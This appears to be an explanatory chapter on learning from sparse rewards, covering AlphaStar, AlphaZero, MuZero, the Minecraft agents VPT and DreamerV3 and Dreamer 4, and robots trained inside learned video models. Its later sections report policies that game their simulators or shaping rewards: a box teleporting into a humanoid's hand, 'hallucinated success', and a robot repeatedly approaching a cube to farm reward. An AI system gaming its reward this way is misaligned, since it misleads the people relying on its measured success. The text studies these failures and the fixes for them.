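StarCraft II is usually a contest between two players who each build an economy and an army. A game lasts about ten minutes and involves thousands of actions, and at each step a player has roughly 10^26 possible choices. Much of what the opponent does is hidden. *StarCraft II* (2017), the paper that introduced the game as a research environment, reports that the standard learning agents of the time could not learn to beat even the easiest built-in opponent.

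Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 StarCraft II agent, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. Its reward for the result was +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with no discounting. They illustrate the difficulty of discovering new strategies with an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it starts to build aircraft and uses them badly, it will lose more often, so training discourages building them. The agent would have to carry out a precise sequence of actions over thousands of steps by luck to discover that aircraft are useful. Self-play alone doesn't solve this, because both copies can keep fighting on the ground and still win half their games.

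AlphaStar used human games to overcome this problem. DeepMind first trained a policy to predict each action in 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. This policy was already better than 84% of ranked human players, and reinforcement learning started from a copy of it.

During reinforcement learning, AlphaStar received a penalty for moving away from the human policy. The penalty was the KL divergence between the two policies, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the human policy sometimes built aircraft, the penalty grew if AlphaStar almost stopped building them, even while its aircraft were losing games.

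The other use of human data was closer to shaping. For some training games, DeepMind took a strategy from a human game and described it by the first 20 buildings and units the player made and by everything the player had built by the end. AlphaStar received this description as an input, along with extra rewards, called pseudo-rewards, for following it. One depended on the edit distance between the human's build order and AlphaStar's, the number of changes needed to turn one into the other. A similar reward compared everything the two had built. DeepMind switched on each reward with a probability of 25%.

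These rewards encourage the agent to keep practising varied strategies. They are not directly tied to winning, and a human build order may be a poor choice against a particular opponent. But because the network receives the strategy as an input, it can learn to follow a weak plan when given one without adopting it in general. For the matches against people, DeepMind removed the input and let AlphaStar choose its own strategy.

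Vinyals and colleagues tested the uses of human data by adding them one at a time. The Elo ratings below are set so that a program that never acts scores 0.

| Agent | Elo |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with no human data | 149 |
| Imitation of human games only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from the imitation policy | 1,020 |
| With the pull towards the human policy added | 1,400 |
| With human strategies added | 1,540 |
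| *Built-in "Very Easy" opponent* | *418* |
| *Built-in "Elite" opponent* | *603* |

Without human data, the agent rated below the "Very Easy" opponent. Starting reinforcement learning from a policy that imitated human play added only 84 points over imitation alone. When training also pulled the agent towards the human policy, the gain rose to 464 points. Without that pull, training probably soon erased much of the variety that the agent had learned from people.

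*AI and Wargaming* (2020) observes that AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top league, only when training started from human demonstrations. That is true of the agents DeepMind built, but it doesn't show that human data is indispensable. DeepMind's tests without human data used one map, one match-up and 10 billion steps. In the full training run, each agent's learner processed about 50,000 steps a second for 44 days, or about 190 billion steps. With 20 times the training, an agent without human data might have improved a great deal, as OpenAI's agents did with more experience, or it might not have improved.

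DeepMind also trained AlphaStar's twelve agents side by side in a league that kept almost 900 saved versions as opponents. Some agents existed only to find weaknesses in the main ones. Such an agent played the current main agent if it won at least 20% of their games. If it won less often, it could play earlier versions instead, each chosen with a probability proportional to x(1 − x), where x was its chance of beating that version. This rule favours opponents of about equal strength.

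On the official game server, the final version of AlphaStar rated above 99.8% of ranked players with each of StarCraft II's three races. Its initial training on human games affected its style as well as its strength. AlphaStar could select groups of units more flexibly than a person can, but Vinyals and colleagues found that it did not seem to exploit this ability, and they attribute that to what it had learned from people.

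### Go without shaping or human games

A hand-written shaping reward was hardly an option for Go. Chess programs had long scored positions with formulas based on expert knowledge, but *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, explains that no one had found rules of thumb that worked for Go. AlphaGo, DeepMind's first Go program, therefore learned from human games before it played against itself. Its successor AlphaGo Zero dropped the human games, and AlphaZero applied the same method to chess and shogi. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero started from random parameters and received a reward of −1, 0 or +1 only at the end of each game.

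AlphaZero's network takes a board position and produces two outputs, a probability for each move (p) and a value (v), which is an estimate of the final result. Before each move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search. It plays out many lines of moves in simulation, favouring moves that the network considers likely or good and moves that it has rarely tried. The share of simulations that went through each available move gives a new set of probabilities, π, which is usually better than the network's first guess. After the game ends with result z, training reduces the following error for every position in it:

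error = (z − v)² − Σ π log p

The first part trains the value estimate to predict the result, and the second trains the network to propose the moves that ranked highest in the search. The full formula also has a small term that keeps the parameters from growing too large.

AlphaZero copes with delayed reward by giving each position its own target π instead of reinforcing every move of a win equally, so a 150-move game provides 150 separate training examples for choosing a move. The targets are poor at first because the values are random. But near the end of a game, the search reaches finished positions, whose true results are known from the rules. The network can then learn to value late positions correctly, which makes the search more reliable a few moves earlier, and accurate values can spread back towards the opening.

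DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate AlphaZero's training games and 64 to train its networks. AlphaZero overtook the champion chess program Stockfish after four hours of training. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, the fully trained version won 28 games and drew the rest. It had also discovered the 12 most common human openings on its own.

The search must compute the position that follows each move, and AlphaZero's programmers supplied the exact rules for this. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which learns a substitute for the rules. One network turns the current board into a list of numbers, the system's internal state. Another takes that state and a possible move and produces the next state and an expected reward. A third estimates the best move and the final result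 from the internal state. Training makes these predictions match real games over five moves at a time, but doesn't require the internal state to reproduce the board.

MuZero therefore has a world model in the sense of a learned simulator, but the model is not pretrained because MuZero learns it and the policy together from the same games. The environment still applies the real rules and determines the winner. On the board games, where the result was again the only reward, MuZero matched AlphaZero and was slightly stronger at Go. Even when it searched for ten seconds per move, compared with about a tenth of a second in training, it did as well as a search with perfect rules.

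Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained MuZero on 57 Atari video games, where it set a new record for average performance. Longer searches helped much less than in Go, and the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations per move, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate. Atari has no opponent to keep the reward frequent, but most of its games give points during play, so MuZero's success there does not show that it could find a single reward at the end of a long solitary task.

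### Conditions that open-ended tasks lack

Most tasks outside games have no opponent whose skill matches the learner's. A hard theorem doesn't become easier when the prover is weak, and a robot learning to cook can fail a million times in a row. Keeping the success rate near one half on such tasks requires a curriculum of easier ones, which often doesn't exist.

Self-play also takes a great many games. Berner and colleagues suggest that their method could solve any continuous, zero-sum contest between two teams if hundreds of thousands of copies can run in parallel. OpenAI concedes that the experience its agent needed can be impractical to collect outside a simulation. A learned model might replace the simulator, but MuZero's model only had to capture a closed system with fixed rules. Its predictions were deterministic, and the method did not directly address games with hidden information,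 such as poker. A kitchen or a large software project involves chance, hidden information and situations that never came up in training.

The reward for winning also matched exactly what the designers wanted. The rules of Go define a win completely, so an agent cannot earn the reward without winning. Outside games, a test of success usually covers only part of what people want. The intermediate rewards in Dota 2 also depended on players already agreeing on measures of progress, such as gold and towers. Go players had no formula for measuring progress, and neither do people working on a new research problem.

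AlphaStar's method needs many demonstrations of people doing the task, a limit that Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge. They also say that choosing build orders to summarize strategy took knowledge of the game. StarCraft II had an unusually large supply of demonstrations, with about 20 million public games according to *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023). There are large text and video records of many other activities, so this requirement is easier to meet outside games than the need for a matched opponent. But a video of someone at work doesn't list every action the person took, as a StarCraft replay does.

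## Finding diamonds in Minecraft

In the video game Minecraft, players explore a randomly generated world of blocks, dig up materials and turn them into tools. There is no evenly matched opponent to keep rewards frequent, and the many gameplay videos online don't record which keys the players pressed. Competitions from 2019 to 2021 made finding a diamond a standard test for reinforcement learning, and three later systems found diamonds with very different kinds of help.

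Diamonds lie deep underground, and a player needs an iron pickaxe to mine them. Players usually collect or craft 12 items in order: logs, planks, sticks, a crafting table, a wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, a stone pickaxe, iron ore, a furnace, iron ingots, an iron pickaxe and the diamond. Experienced players take about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions at the game's rate of 20 per second.

An agent that acts at random doesn't collect even a log, the first item needed to get a diamond. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, point out that a player facing a tree must hold the attack button for 60 consecutive actions to get one log. A policy that presses the button at random half the time has a 1 in 2^60 chance, or about one in a quintillion, of doing this in any given 60 actions. At 20 actions per second, it would take more than three billion years on average to get the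 log.

### VPT and the pull of human play

To learn from the online videos, OpenAI first had to work out what the players had pressed. It paid people to play Minecraft and recorded their screens, key presses and mouse movements. It used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train an inverse-dynamics model, a network that infers each action from the frames before and after it. This is much easier than predicting what a player will do next, because the later frames show the action's result. For example, if a block is cracking, the player was probably holding the attack button.

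The labelling network correctly identified 90.6% of key presses in recordings left out of its training. OpenAI then used it to label about 70,000 hours of video, filtered from 270,000 hours found online. Further tests suggested that 100 hours of recorded play, costing about $2,000, would have been enough to train the network.

A second network, with half a billion parameters, learned to imitate the labelled actions. It could chop down trees, but it made only 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, while the paid players made 5.44. More imitation training on videos about starting a new game produced an "early-game" model that made 2.5 times as many tables but showed no new skills, and neither model could make even a wooden pickaxe.

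Baker and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning to a smaller version of the model, with 248 million parameters. The goal was to craft a diamond pickaxe within 10 minutes, which is harder than finding a diamond because the pickaxe takes three diamonds and two sticks. They designed the reward by working backwards from the pickaxe and listing everything a player needs to make it.

| Items | Reward |
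|---|---|
| Eight kinds of wood and stone item, from logs to the furnace | 1 for each kind |
| Coal and torches | 2 for each kind |
| Iron ore, iron ingots and iron pickaxe | 4 for each kind |
| Diamonds | 2.67 for each diamond, without limit |
| Diamond pickaxes | 8 for each pickaxe, without limit |

For items that players collect in bulk, the agent earns the reward in parts, such as 1/20 for each of the first 20 planks. The rewards available before the first diamond total 24.

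Even with these rewards, an agent can go a long time without earning one. People often take more than 10,000 actions to find a diamond after making an iron pickaxe. The rewards can also encourage the wrong behavior. Once the agent has a wooden pickaxe, the quickest way to earn the cobblestone reward is to dig straight down, but the agent then leaves behind the crafting table it needs to make a stone pickaxe.

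Like AlphaStar, the agent received a penalty for moving away from its pretrained policy, measured by KL divergence. The penalty replaced the bonus for random behaviour that many reinforcement learning methods use to encourage exploration. When the agent has no reason to prefer one action over another, the penalty pushes it towards what a person would probably do, rather than towards pressing random keys as the bonus would. The penalty's weight started at 0.2 and shrank by 0.05% after each of about 4,000 rounds of training. It ended near 0.03, which left the agent freer to depart from human habits that earned little reward.

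Baker and colleagues changed the starting policy and the penalty but kept the same rewards.

| Starting policy | Penalty | Progress after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Random parameters | No | Occasional sticks from breaking leaves |
| Video model | Yes | Iron ore and furnaces, but no iron ingots |
| Early-game model | No | Logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |
| Early-game model | Yes | Iron pickaxes in over 80% of episodes, diamonds in almost 20%, diamond pickaxes in 2.5% |

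The item rewards were not enough on their own. The agent that started with random parameters never learned to collect logs reliably, so it rarely got close to the later rewards. The video model went much further but got stuck at smelting iron, probably because it was so unlikely to use the furnace correctly that it never found the reward for doing so. The early-game model differed only in its extra imitation training, which was enough for it to smelt iron and go on to find diamonds.

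Without the penalty, the early-game model didn't learn to get any items beyond the four it could already get. Baker and colleagues suggest that it forgot the later skills before they led to any reward. The videos had shown people smelting iron, but the agent can't use this knowledge until it has ore and a furnace. In the meantime, training to chop more wood can overwrite it. They tried five learning rates for the version without the penalty and used the best, so poor tuning is a less likely explanation. But they trained each version only once, so small differences between runs could be chance.

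Video PreTraining (VPT) did not test a pretrained agent rewarded only for the diamond pickaxe. Such an agent would probably score zero on every attempt, because a policy that can't make a wooden pickaxe will practically never make a diamond one. VPT therefore needed both pretraining and item rewards. Pretraining made the agent likely enough to obtain each next item by chance, and the rewards then reinforced the actions that produced it.

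The final agent got iron pickaxes and diamonds more often than human players did. Players trying to make a diamond pickaxe in the same 10 minutes got an iron pickaxe in 57% of attempts and a diamond in 15%. But they completed the diamond pickaxe in 12% of attempts, nearly five times as often as the agent.

### DreamerV3 and a simulator built from experience

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presents DreamerV3, a Google DeepMind system that does not use the human recordings. It starts with random parameters and learns a simulator of the game from its own play.

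DreamerV3 trains three parts at the same time: a world model, an actor and a critic. The world model compresses what the agent observes into a short code. It learns to predict the next code, the reward and whether the episode will end, given the current situation and the agent's action. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow. The world model learns from stored records of the agent playing the real game. To train the actor, the system starts from a stored situation, and the world model predicts the next 15 steps while the actor chooses what to do.

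This design helps when rewards are rare because the world model can learn from every frame, even in a batch with no rewards, by comparing its predictions with what the game showed. When Hafner and colleagues tested the parts separately on 14 tasks, performance depended mostly on learning to reconstruct the observations, and less on learning to predict rewards.

Fifteen steps of Minecraft last only three quarters of a second, so the critic has to account for everything later. At each imagined step, the critic learns to predict the target

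R_t = r_t + γ[(1 − λ)v_t + λR_{t+1}]

where r_t is the predicted reward, v_t is the critic's estimate, and λ = 0.95 sets how much the target relies on the rest of the imagined rollout. At the last step, R is simply the critic's estimate. The actor learns to favour actions for which R_t turns out higher than the critic's estimate. If the agent often finds iron ore in a certain kind of cave, the critic learns to value being in the cave, then being at its entrance, and so on back. In this way a chain of short rollouts can cover a longer plan.

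The discount factor still limits how far back value can propagate. With DreamerV3's γ of 0.997, a reward of 1 is worth 0.37 when it is 17 seconds away and 0.03 when it is a minute away. Over the 10,000 actions that people often need between the iron pickaxe and the diamond, it shrinks to less than a trillionth. The agent can learn to collect a nearby diamond, but it has almost no incentive to begin a long search for one.

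Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Open-World Reinforcement Learning over Long Short-Term Imagination*, call DreamerV3 "short-sighted" for training on such short rollouts. Their own system can skip ahead in its imagined rollouts. When a tree comes into view, for example, it can predict the situation after the agent has walked up to the tree, without simulating every step. It also uses a pretrained network to identify the relevant parts of the image, and gives the agent an extra reward for keeping relevant objects near the centre of its view. They report better results than earlier methods on a set of Minecraft tasks, but because the system combines both changes, part of the improvement could come from the added reward shaping.

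DreamerV3 also depended on intermediate rewards. The diamond benchmark gives +1 for each of the 12 items, once per episode, so an agent can collect 11 of the 12 points without finding a diamond. Hafner and colleagues describe this as a sparse reward. The rewards are sparse compared with the number of actions, but a reward for success alone would be zero until the agent obtained a diamond. *Decoupling Planning and Control for Instructable Agents* (2026), which uses the same task, more accurately calls the measure a "shaped milestone reward".

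After 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play, DreamerV3 averaged 9.1 points per episode, which roughly corresponds to making a furnace. Three standard algorithms that learn without imagined rollouts received the same rewards and averaged between 5.1 and 7.1. All ten DreamerV3 runs found a diamond, whereas the other algorithms' best runs got only as far as the iron pickaxe.

DreamerV3 saw no demonstrations, and when the work appeared in *Nature* in April 2025, Scientific American reported that an AI had found diamonds "without being shown how to play". But the list of rewards specified what to collect, and the agent's inputs included a record of the milestones it had already reached. It also played a simpler version of the game than VPT. It could craft an item with a single command, while VPT had to drag materials around a menu with the mouse. Hafner and colleagues also made blocks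 easier to break, because an agent that chooses its actions partly at random struggles to hold a button down. That change removes most of the one-in-a-quintillion problem with the first log.

The comparison between DreamerV3 and the three standard algorithms supports the claim that, with milestone rewards and simple controls, an agent learning from scratch can get further if it has a learned simulator. It does not show that human data was only a stopgap for VPT.

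### Dreamer 4 and practice without the game

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduces Dreamer 4, which returns to learning from human recordings and to using the ordinary keyboard and mouse. Dreamer 4 never acts in Minecraft during training. This matters for robots, because letting a half-trained policy practise in the real world can be slow or dangerous.

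The data came from OpenAI's VPT project and consists of 2,541 hours of people playing, with their actions and a log of events such as mining a block or crafting a tool. Dreamer 4 uses these recordings in three stages:

1. A world model with 2 billion parameters learns to generate the next video frame from the previous frames and the player's actions.
2. The same network learns to imitate the players and to predict rewards. There are 20 tasks, such as mining a log or crafting a furnace. The reward is 1 when the recorded player completes the chosen task and 0 otherwise.
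3. The policy practises inside the world model. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of actions that turn out better than a value estimate predicted, and lowers the probability of those that turn out worse.

Each imagined rollout begins from a moment in the recordings, and half of the sampled passages show the player completing one of the tasks. This largely avoids the problem that an agent starting with an empty inventory rarely succeeds. The policy can practise mining diamonds from a point where the player already had an iron pickaxe, so it doesn't have to make one first.

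Practice on this scale also needs a fast simulator. The simulator generates each frame by starting from random noise and cleaning it up over several passes through the network. An ordinary version of this method took 64 passes and generated 0.8 frames per second on one graphics processor. Dreamer 4 needs four passes and runs at 21 frames per second, slightly faster than the game.

To test the simulator's accuracy, Hafner and colleagues had a person play inside it. The player could complete 14 of 16 short tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with five in the best earlier Minecraft simulator they tested. But the model's context covers only 9.6 seconds, and items in the imagined inventory sometimes blur or change. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that the accuracy of a world model and the coverage of its data generally limit training inside it. A policy might also learn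 to exploit errors in the simulator or the reward predictor.

Like VPT, Dreamer 4 penalizes the trained policy for moving away from the imitated policy, but it measures the KL divergence in the opposite direction. As the trained policy stops taking an action that the imitated policy takes 10% of the time, VPT's divergence grows without limit, which protects skills the agent might need later. Dreamer 4's divergence levels off at about 0.1 in this case. It becomes large when the trained policy often does something that people almost never did, which helps keep the agent in situations the recordings cover.

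Hafner and colleagues evaluated the agent in the real game over 1,000 one-hour episodes and compared it with several agents that only imitated people. The table shows how often each agent obtained an item.

| Agent | Stone pickaxe | Iron ingot | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPT's early-game model, before reinforcement learning | 0% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Imitation from random parameters | 53.8% | 4.3% | 0.6% | 0% |
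| Imitation from Gemma 3, a vision-language model | 76.7% | 22.5% | 11.2% | 0% |
| Imitation from the world model, without task prompts | 38.4% | 1.2% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Imitation from the world model | 89.4% | 27.8% | 16.9% | 0% |
| Dreamer 4, with practice in imagination | 90.1% | 39.5% | 29.0% | 0.7% |

Practice in imagination raised the success rate for iron pickaxes from 16.9% to 29.0%, and only agents that practiced this way found diamonds. They did so in just seven episodes (0.7%), so the iron pickaxe result is better evidence that the practice helped. Successful agents also made an iron pickaxe faster, in 13.3 minutes on average instead of 17.0.

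Most of the progress up to the iron pickaxe came earlier in the process. Imitation starting from the world model succeeded 16.9% of the time, compared with 0.6% from random parameters. It also did better than imitation starting from Gemma 3, which had seen far more data, though presumably little of it about Minecraft. Learning to predict video therefore seems to give a network knowledge that is useful for acting, even before anyone uses it as a simulator.

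The task prompts mattered even more. During evaluation, a fixed list of 25 instructions guided the agent from mining ten logs to mining diamonds. An agent trained by imitation from the same world model, without prompts in training or in play, made an iron pickaxe in only 0.1% of episodes. Dreamer 4 learned how to carry out each step, but people supplied the order. Because the list is not a reward, it gives the agent no incentive to collect points, but it contains much of the same knowledge as VPT's reward table.

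Hafner and colleagues say that Dreamer 4 outperforms VPT's imitation agent with 100 times less data, but this counts all 270,000 hours of video that OpenAI collected. OpenAI trained on the 70,000 hours left after filtering, about 28 times as much as Dreamer 4 used. The full VPT agent, after reinforcement learning in the real game, found diamonds far more often than Dreamer 4.

Like VPT, Dreamer 4 could probably learn from video that mostly lacks recorded actions. In a separate test, the world model was trained on all the video but with actions for only 100 hours of it. It predicted the effects of actions nearly as well as a model trained with all the actions, reaching 85% of the possible improvement on one measure of image quality and 100% on another. The agent that found diamonds was not trained this way. According to the technology blog Noqta (2026), a small team published OpenDreamer,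 an open reproduction of Dreamer 4 with its training code, in July 2026. This should make such ideas easier to test.

### Finding one diamond and finding them reliably

Every DreamerV3 run found a diamond, but at the end of training only 0.4% of episodes, or about 1 in 250, included one. A run's 100 million steps are enough for about 2,800 full-length episodes, so even a 0.4% success rate would produce about 11 diamonds per run.

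Training needs a first success, but a person who wants to use the agent cares about the rate. The three systems' rates come from quite different conditions:

| | VPT | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human recordings | 70,000 hours of video and 1,962 hours with actions | None | 2,541 hours with actions |
| Practice in the real game | About 200,000 hours | About 1,400 hours | None |
| Crafting | With the mouse | Single commands | With the mouse |
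| Length of an episode | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Episodes with a diamond | Almost 20% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

VPT found diamonds at by far the highest rate despite having the least time per episode, but it also had the most human data and over 100 times as much practice in the game as DreamerV3. We can't tell from these results how much each contributed. DreamerV3 found its first diamonds after 1,400 hours of play and was still improving when its training budget ran out, which shows that finding a first diamond takes far less training than finding diamonds reliably.

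By 2026, agents built on general language models had gone well beyond finding diamonds. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026) describes agents built on a Google model that finished the whole game. It also mentions a single agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, that finished the game by calling 37 high-level game commands. Such commands spare the agent most of the fine control that VPT had to learn, so the results are not directly comparable.

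Reliability is also a problem for such agents. *EviCraft* (2026) tested several language models in hour-long games. The agents made an iron pickaxe in 82% to 92% of runs, usually with more than 40 minutes left, but found a diamond in only 32% to 40%. When they also had access to the game's data about the surrounding world, they found one in 76% to 94% of runs. Most of the failures therefore seem to come from the search for diamonds that are out of sight, and a list of milestones gives no guidance for that search.

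Doubling the length of the game from one hour to two raised one model's success rate from 32% to 46%. Two independent one-hour attempts, each with a 32% chance of success, would have given a rate of 54%, even though the second would have had to start again without a pickaxe. A run that has failed for an hour therefore seems less likely to succeed in the next hour than a fresh one, perhaps because the agent keeps searching in the same unproductive way.

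## Robots trained inside learned video models

Dreamer 4 learned to find diamonds by practising inside a learned model of Minecraft, and researchers now train robots in a similar way, inside video models of real rooms. The main danger of this method appeared in one of its first demonstrations. In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to dodge fireballs in a version of the game Doom, scored by how long it survived. A network first learned from recorded play to predict what would happen next, and the agent then practised only inside those predictions. In their survey *World Models* (2026), Zidan, Pan and colleagues credit this work with reviving the idea of a world model in reinforcement learning.

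In the predicted game, the agent at first learned to move in a way that kept the monsters from firing and made any fireball that began to form fade away. The monsters in the real game fire however the agent moves, so the policy failed there.

Ha and Schmidhuber addressed this problem by adding randomness. Their network gave probabilities for several possible next moments, and raising a setting called the temperature made the predicted game follow the less likely ones more often. This made it harder for the agent to rely on a trick that worked only when the network made a particular wrong prediction. With the temperature near zero, the predicted monsters didn't fire, and the agent survived for about 2,100 time steps in the predicted game but only about 190 in the real one, no better than random play. At the best temperature, it survived for about 900 steps in the predicted game and 1,100 in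 the real one. Raising the temperature further made the predicted game harder and lowered the real score again.

### Why robots practise in a learned simulator

Walking robots already learn well in ordinary physics simulators. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) explain that handling objects is harder to simulate because the robot's actions change the things around it. Their examples include a bag of gravel, a drinks can that bends as its tab comes up, and a T-shirt being folded. With a learned video model, researchers don't have to write physical rules for each of these.

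Practising on the real robot instead of in simulation would take too long. In one of Amigo and colleagues' experiments, PPO used 25 million simulated steps. At the robot's rate of ten steps a second, that many steps would take 29 days of continuous practice, not counting the time to put objects back.

Training selects whatever behaviour scores highest in the simulator, whether it scores well because it works or because the simulator wrongly predicts that it will. Suppose a simulator correctly predicts the success rates of 995 out of 1,000 behaviours, but shows the other five always succeeding when they would always fail. If the best behaviour really succeeds 80% of the time, those five will rank above it. A policy that maximizes the simulator's score will therefore fail, even though the simulator is 99.5% accurate. Further training in the simulator will keep reinforcing the mistake, which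 real-world practice would soon expose.

### The box that jumped into the robot's hand

In Amigo and colleagues' hardest task, a Unitree G1 humanoid robot had to grasp a box by its flexible handle and lift it above a table. They first recorded 16.5 hours of "play", in which the robot moved and handled the box without following a fixed task. They then trained a 1.4-billion-parameter video model on these recordings to predict the camera's view. People labelled the frames that showed task-relevant behaviour, and another network learned to reward similar frames, so the policy could earn reward before it had lifted the box.

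The policy began with random parameters and had no demonstrations to imitate. Each simulated attempt started from a recorded moment and lasted 64 steps, or 6.4 seconds. Amigo and colleagues calculated how the reward would change if each action were slightly different. This gives more information per attempt than PPO, which tries actions and reinforces the ones that score well, but it requires computing derivatives through a model of the world. Doing this through the large video model would have taken 128 high-end graphics processors, so they used the large model to generate the images and a much smaller one to estimate the effects of changing an action.

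The policy's attempts soon exposed faults in the simulator. In one simulated attempt, the hand moved into a lifting pose without holding anything, and the box teleported into its grasp. In another, the hand stayed at a distance and drew the box towards it with what Amigo and colleagues call an "invisible force".

To correct these faults, the researchers ran the exploiting policies on the real robot, where the box stayed put, and recorded the results. They then trained the simulator further on the original play and all the new recordings, gave it a new reward network and repeated the process. Each exploit therefore gave them data from a situation that the simulator had got wrong. Seven rounds added 4.4 hours of data, and no round needed more than an hour. People also explored the simulator through a virtual-reality headset to look for weak spots, where they recorded more data.

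After this patching, the box no longer moved by itself in the simulator in the examples that Amigo and colleagues show. On the real robot, the final policy succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts, compared with 7 for a policy that imitated demonstrations and 1 for a policy trained with PPO in the same simulator. The one-attempt lead over imitation is weak evidence that practice in the simulator works better. These results also don't measure the benefit of patching, which would require a comparison with a policy trained in the unpatched simulator.

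The quality of the simulator mattered. When Amigo and colleagues also used the small model to generate the practice images, the policies failed every attempt at all three robot tasks. The small model's predictions for the humanoid were less accurate than the large model's and varied too little to reflect how wrong they were. Ha and Schmidhuber's randomness was a crude fix for this second fault.

A different problem arose when a four-legged robot had to push a cube into a football goal. Frames of the robot working towards the goal earned 1, and frames with the cube in the goal earned 10. With short episodes, PPO learned to approach the cube and back away repeatedly, collecting the smaller reward. This resembles the circling bicycle, and a more accurate simulator might not have prevented it. Doubling the episode length helped, but PPO still succeeded in only 4 of 10 attempts on the real robot,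 compared with 9 of 10 for Amigo and colleagues' method.

### PlayWorld and imagined success

A video model can only learn what happens after a mistake if its training data contains mistakes. Most robot video models learn from demonstrations, in which a person usually completes the task. *PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained this way often produce "hallucinated success", where the robot's fingers miss the object but the generated video shows them picking it up.

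PlayWorld collects varied data by letting a robot arm play without supervision. A vision-language model proposes a task based on what is on the table, such as putting a carrot in a bowl, and a second network turns the instruction into movements. Unusual wording often makes this second network behave differently, so the system varies the wording to produce slips, collisions and missed grasps. If an object drifts towards the edge of the workspace, the next instruction is to bring it back. The arm can run for up to eight hours this way, and Yin and colleagues collected 30 hours of play.

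Simulators trained on six hours of robot play or six hours of human demonstrations predicted successful attempts almost equally well. For missed grasps, the simulator trained on robot play had a lower visual error, 0.066 compared with 0.080 on a standard measure. Yin and colleagues used this simulator to predict the success rates of 18 policies, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with the rates on the real robot. Data from people playing freely with the objects was also varied, but it gave the worst predictions of all. Yin and colleagues suggest that this play differed too much from what the policies do.

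They also used the simulator to improve policies that had learned from only five to ten demonstrations. Each policy generates a movement by starting from random noise and refining it. Yin and colleagues froze the policy and trained a small network to choose the starting noise, which steers the robot towards movements that the policy can already produce. The reward at each step was the change in a network's estimate of progress:

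reward = progress after the step − progress before it

The dense reward is close to the potential-based form of Ng and colleagues, so moving back and forth earns almost nothing. But there was no separate reward for the task, so errors in the progress estimate can change which policy is best. Behaviour often improved within 10 to 20 attempts with the dense reward, while similar gains took substantially more practice with a reward of 0 or 1 at the end.

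Yin and colleagues report that practice in PlayWorld raised success on the real robot by up to 65%. In their introduction, they describe this as a gain over the original policy, but in their results section, they describe it as a gain over practice in a simulator trained on demonstrations. It is therefore unclear how much practice in PlayWorld improved the original policy.

Some policies exploited the simulators trained on demonstrations, which sometimes lowered their success on the real robot. But policies that took senseless actions in simulation often still worked well in reality. Yin and colleagues suggest that such a policy learns useful skills along with its tricks, and that the tricks do little harm if the situations that trigger them never occur in the real world. For example, a policy might learn what to do after a cup duplicates itself, which happens only in simulation.

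Long training was more harmful. A small error in depth or contact can turn a near miss into a simulated success, and a policy that practises for long enough may learn to rely on that error. Its simulated score then keeps rising while its real success rate falls. Yin and colleagues recommend testing the policy on the real robot and stopping training when it gets worse, or penalizing the policy for moving away from the pretrained one. They don't report how much success either measure recovers. Their own method already kept the policy fairly close to its starting point by freezing most of it, but its real success rate still fell.

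Like Ha and Schmidhuber, they found that randomness in the predictions made policies more robust. They attribute this to the policy practising on a variety of futures, which would help even if it had found no errors in the model to exploit.

### Discounting rewards for suspect predictions

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, kept their simulator fixed and changed the reward instead. Their system generates eight frames at a time, and a detector gives each clip a hallucination score H between 0 and 1. To train the detector, they generated video for recorded movements and measured how far it departed from the real recording in appearance, depth and motion, together with its image quality. During practice there is no real recording for comparison, so the detector has to judge from the generated clip, the movements and earlier images. The reward R then becomes

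adjusted reward = (1 − α × H) × R

where α sets the strength of the discount. With α = 0.3, a success worth 1 is still worth at least 0.7 however unlikely the video looks.

The policy learns with GRPO. If two attempts in a group succeed, the discount gives the more believable one a larger advantage. But if a suspect success is the only attempt in the group with a nonzero reward, GRPO cancels the discount when it divides by the standard deviation. In a group of eight, that attempt gets an advantage of about 2.5 whether its reward is 1 or 0.7. The discount is therefore least useful when real successes are rare.

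Chen and colleagues tested the method on three sets of tasks from LIBERO, a simulated robotics benchmark. They started with a policy trained on one demonstration of each task. The table shows percentage success rates after 200 rounds of training.

| Tasks | Starting policy | Practice without the detector | Practice with the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 61.5 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| Goal | 48.2 | 64.0 | 61.6 |
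| Object | 36.3 | 49.6 | 52.2 |
| Average | 48.7 | 60.9 | 63.7 |

Most of the 15-point average gain came from practice in the simulator, and the detector added 2.8 points. The detector helped most on Spatial and slightly hurt performance on Goal. With α = 1, Goal reached 66.2%, but someone choosing α for a new task would not know the best value in advance. Chen and colleagues say in one place that they tuned α for each set of tasks and in another that they used 0.3 throughout. The figures in the table fit the second account.

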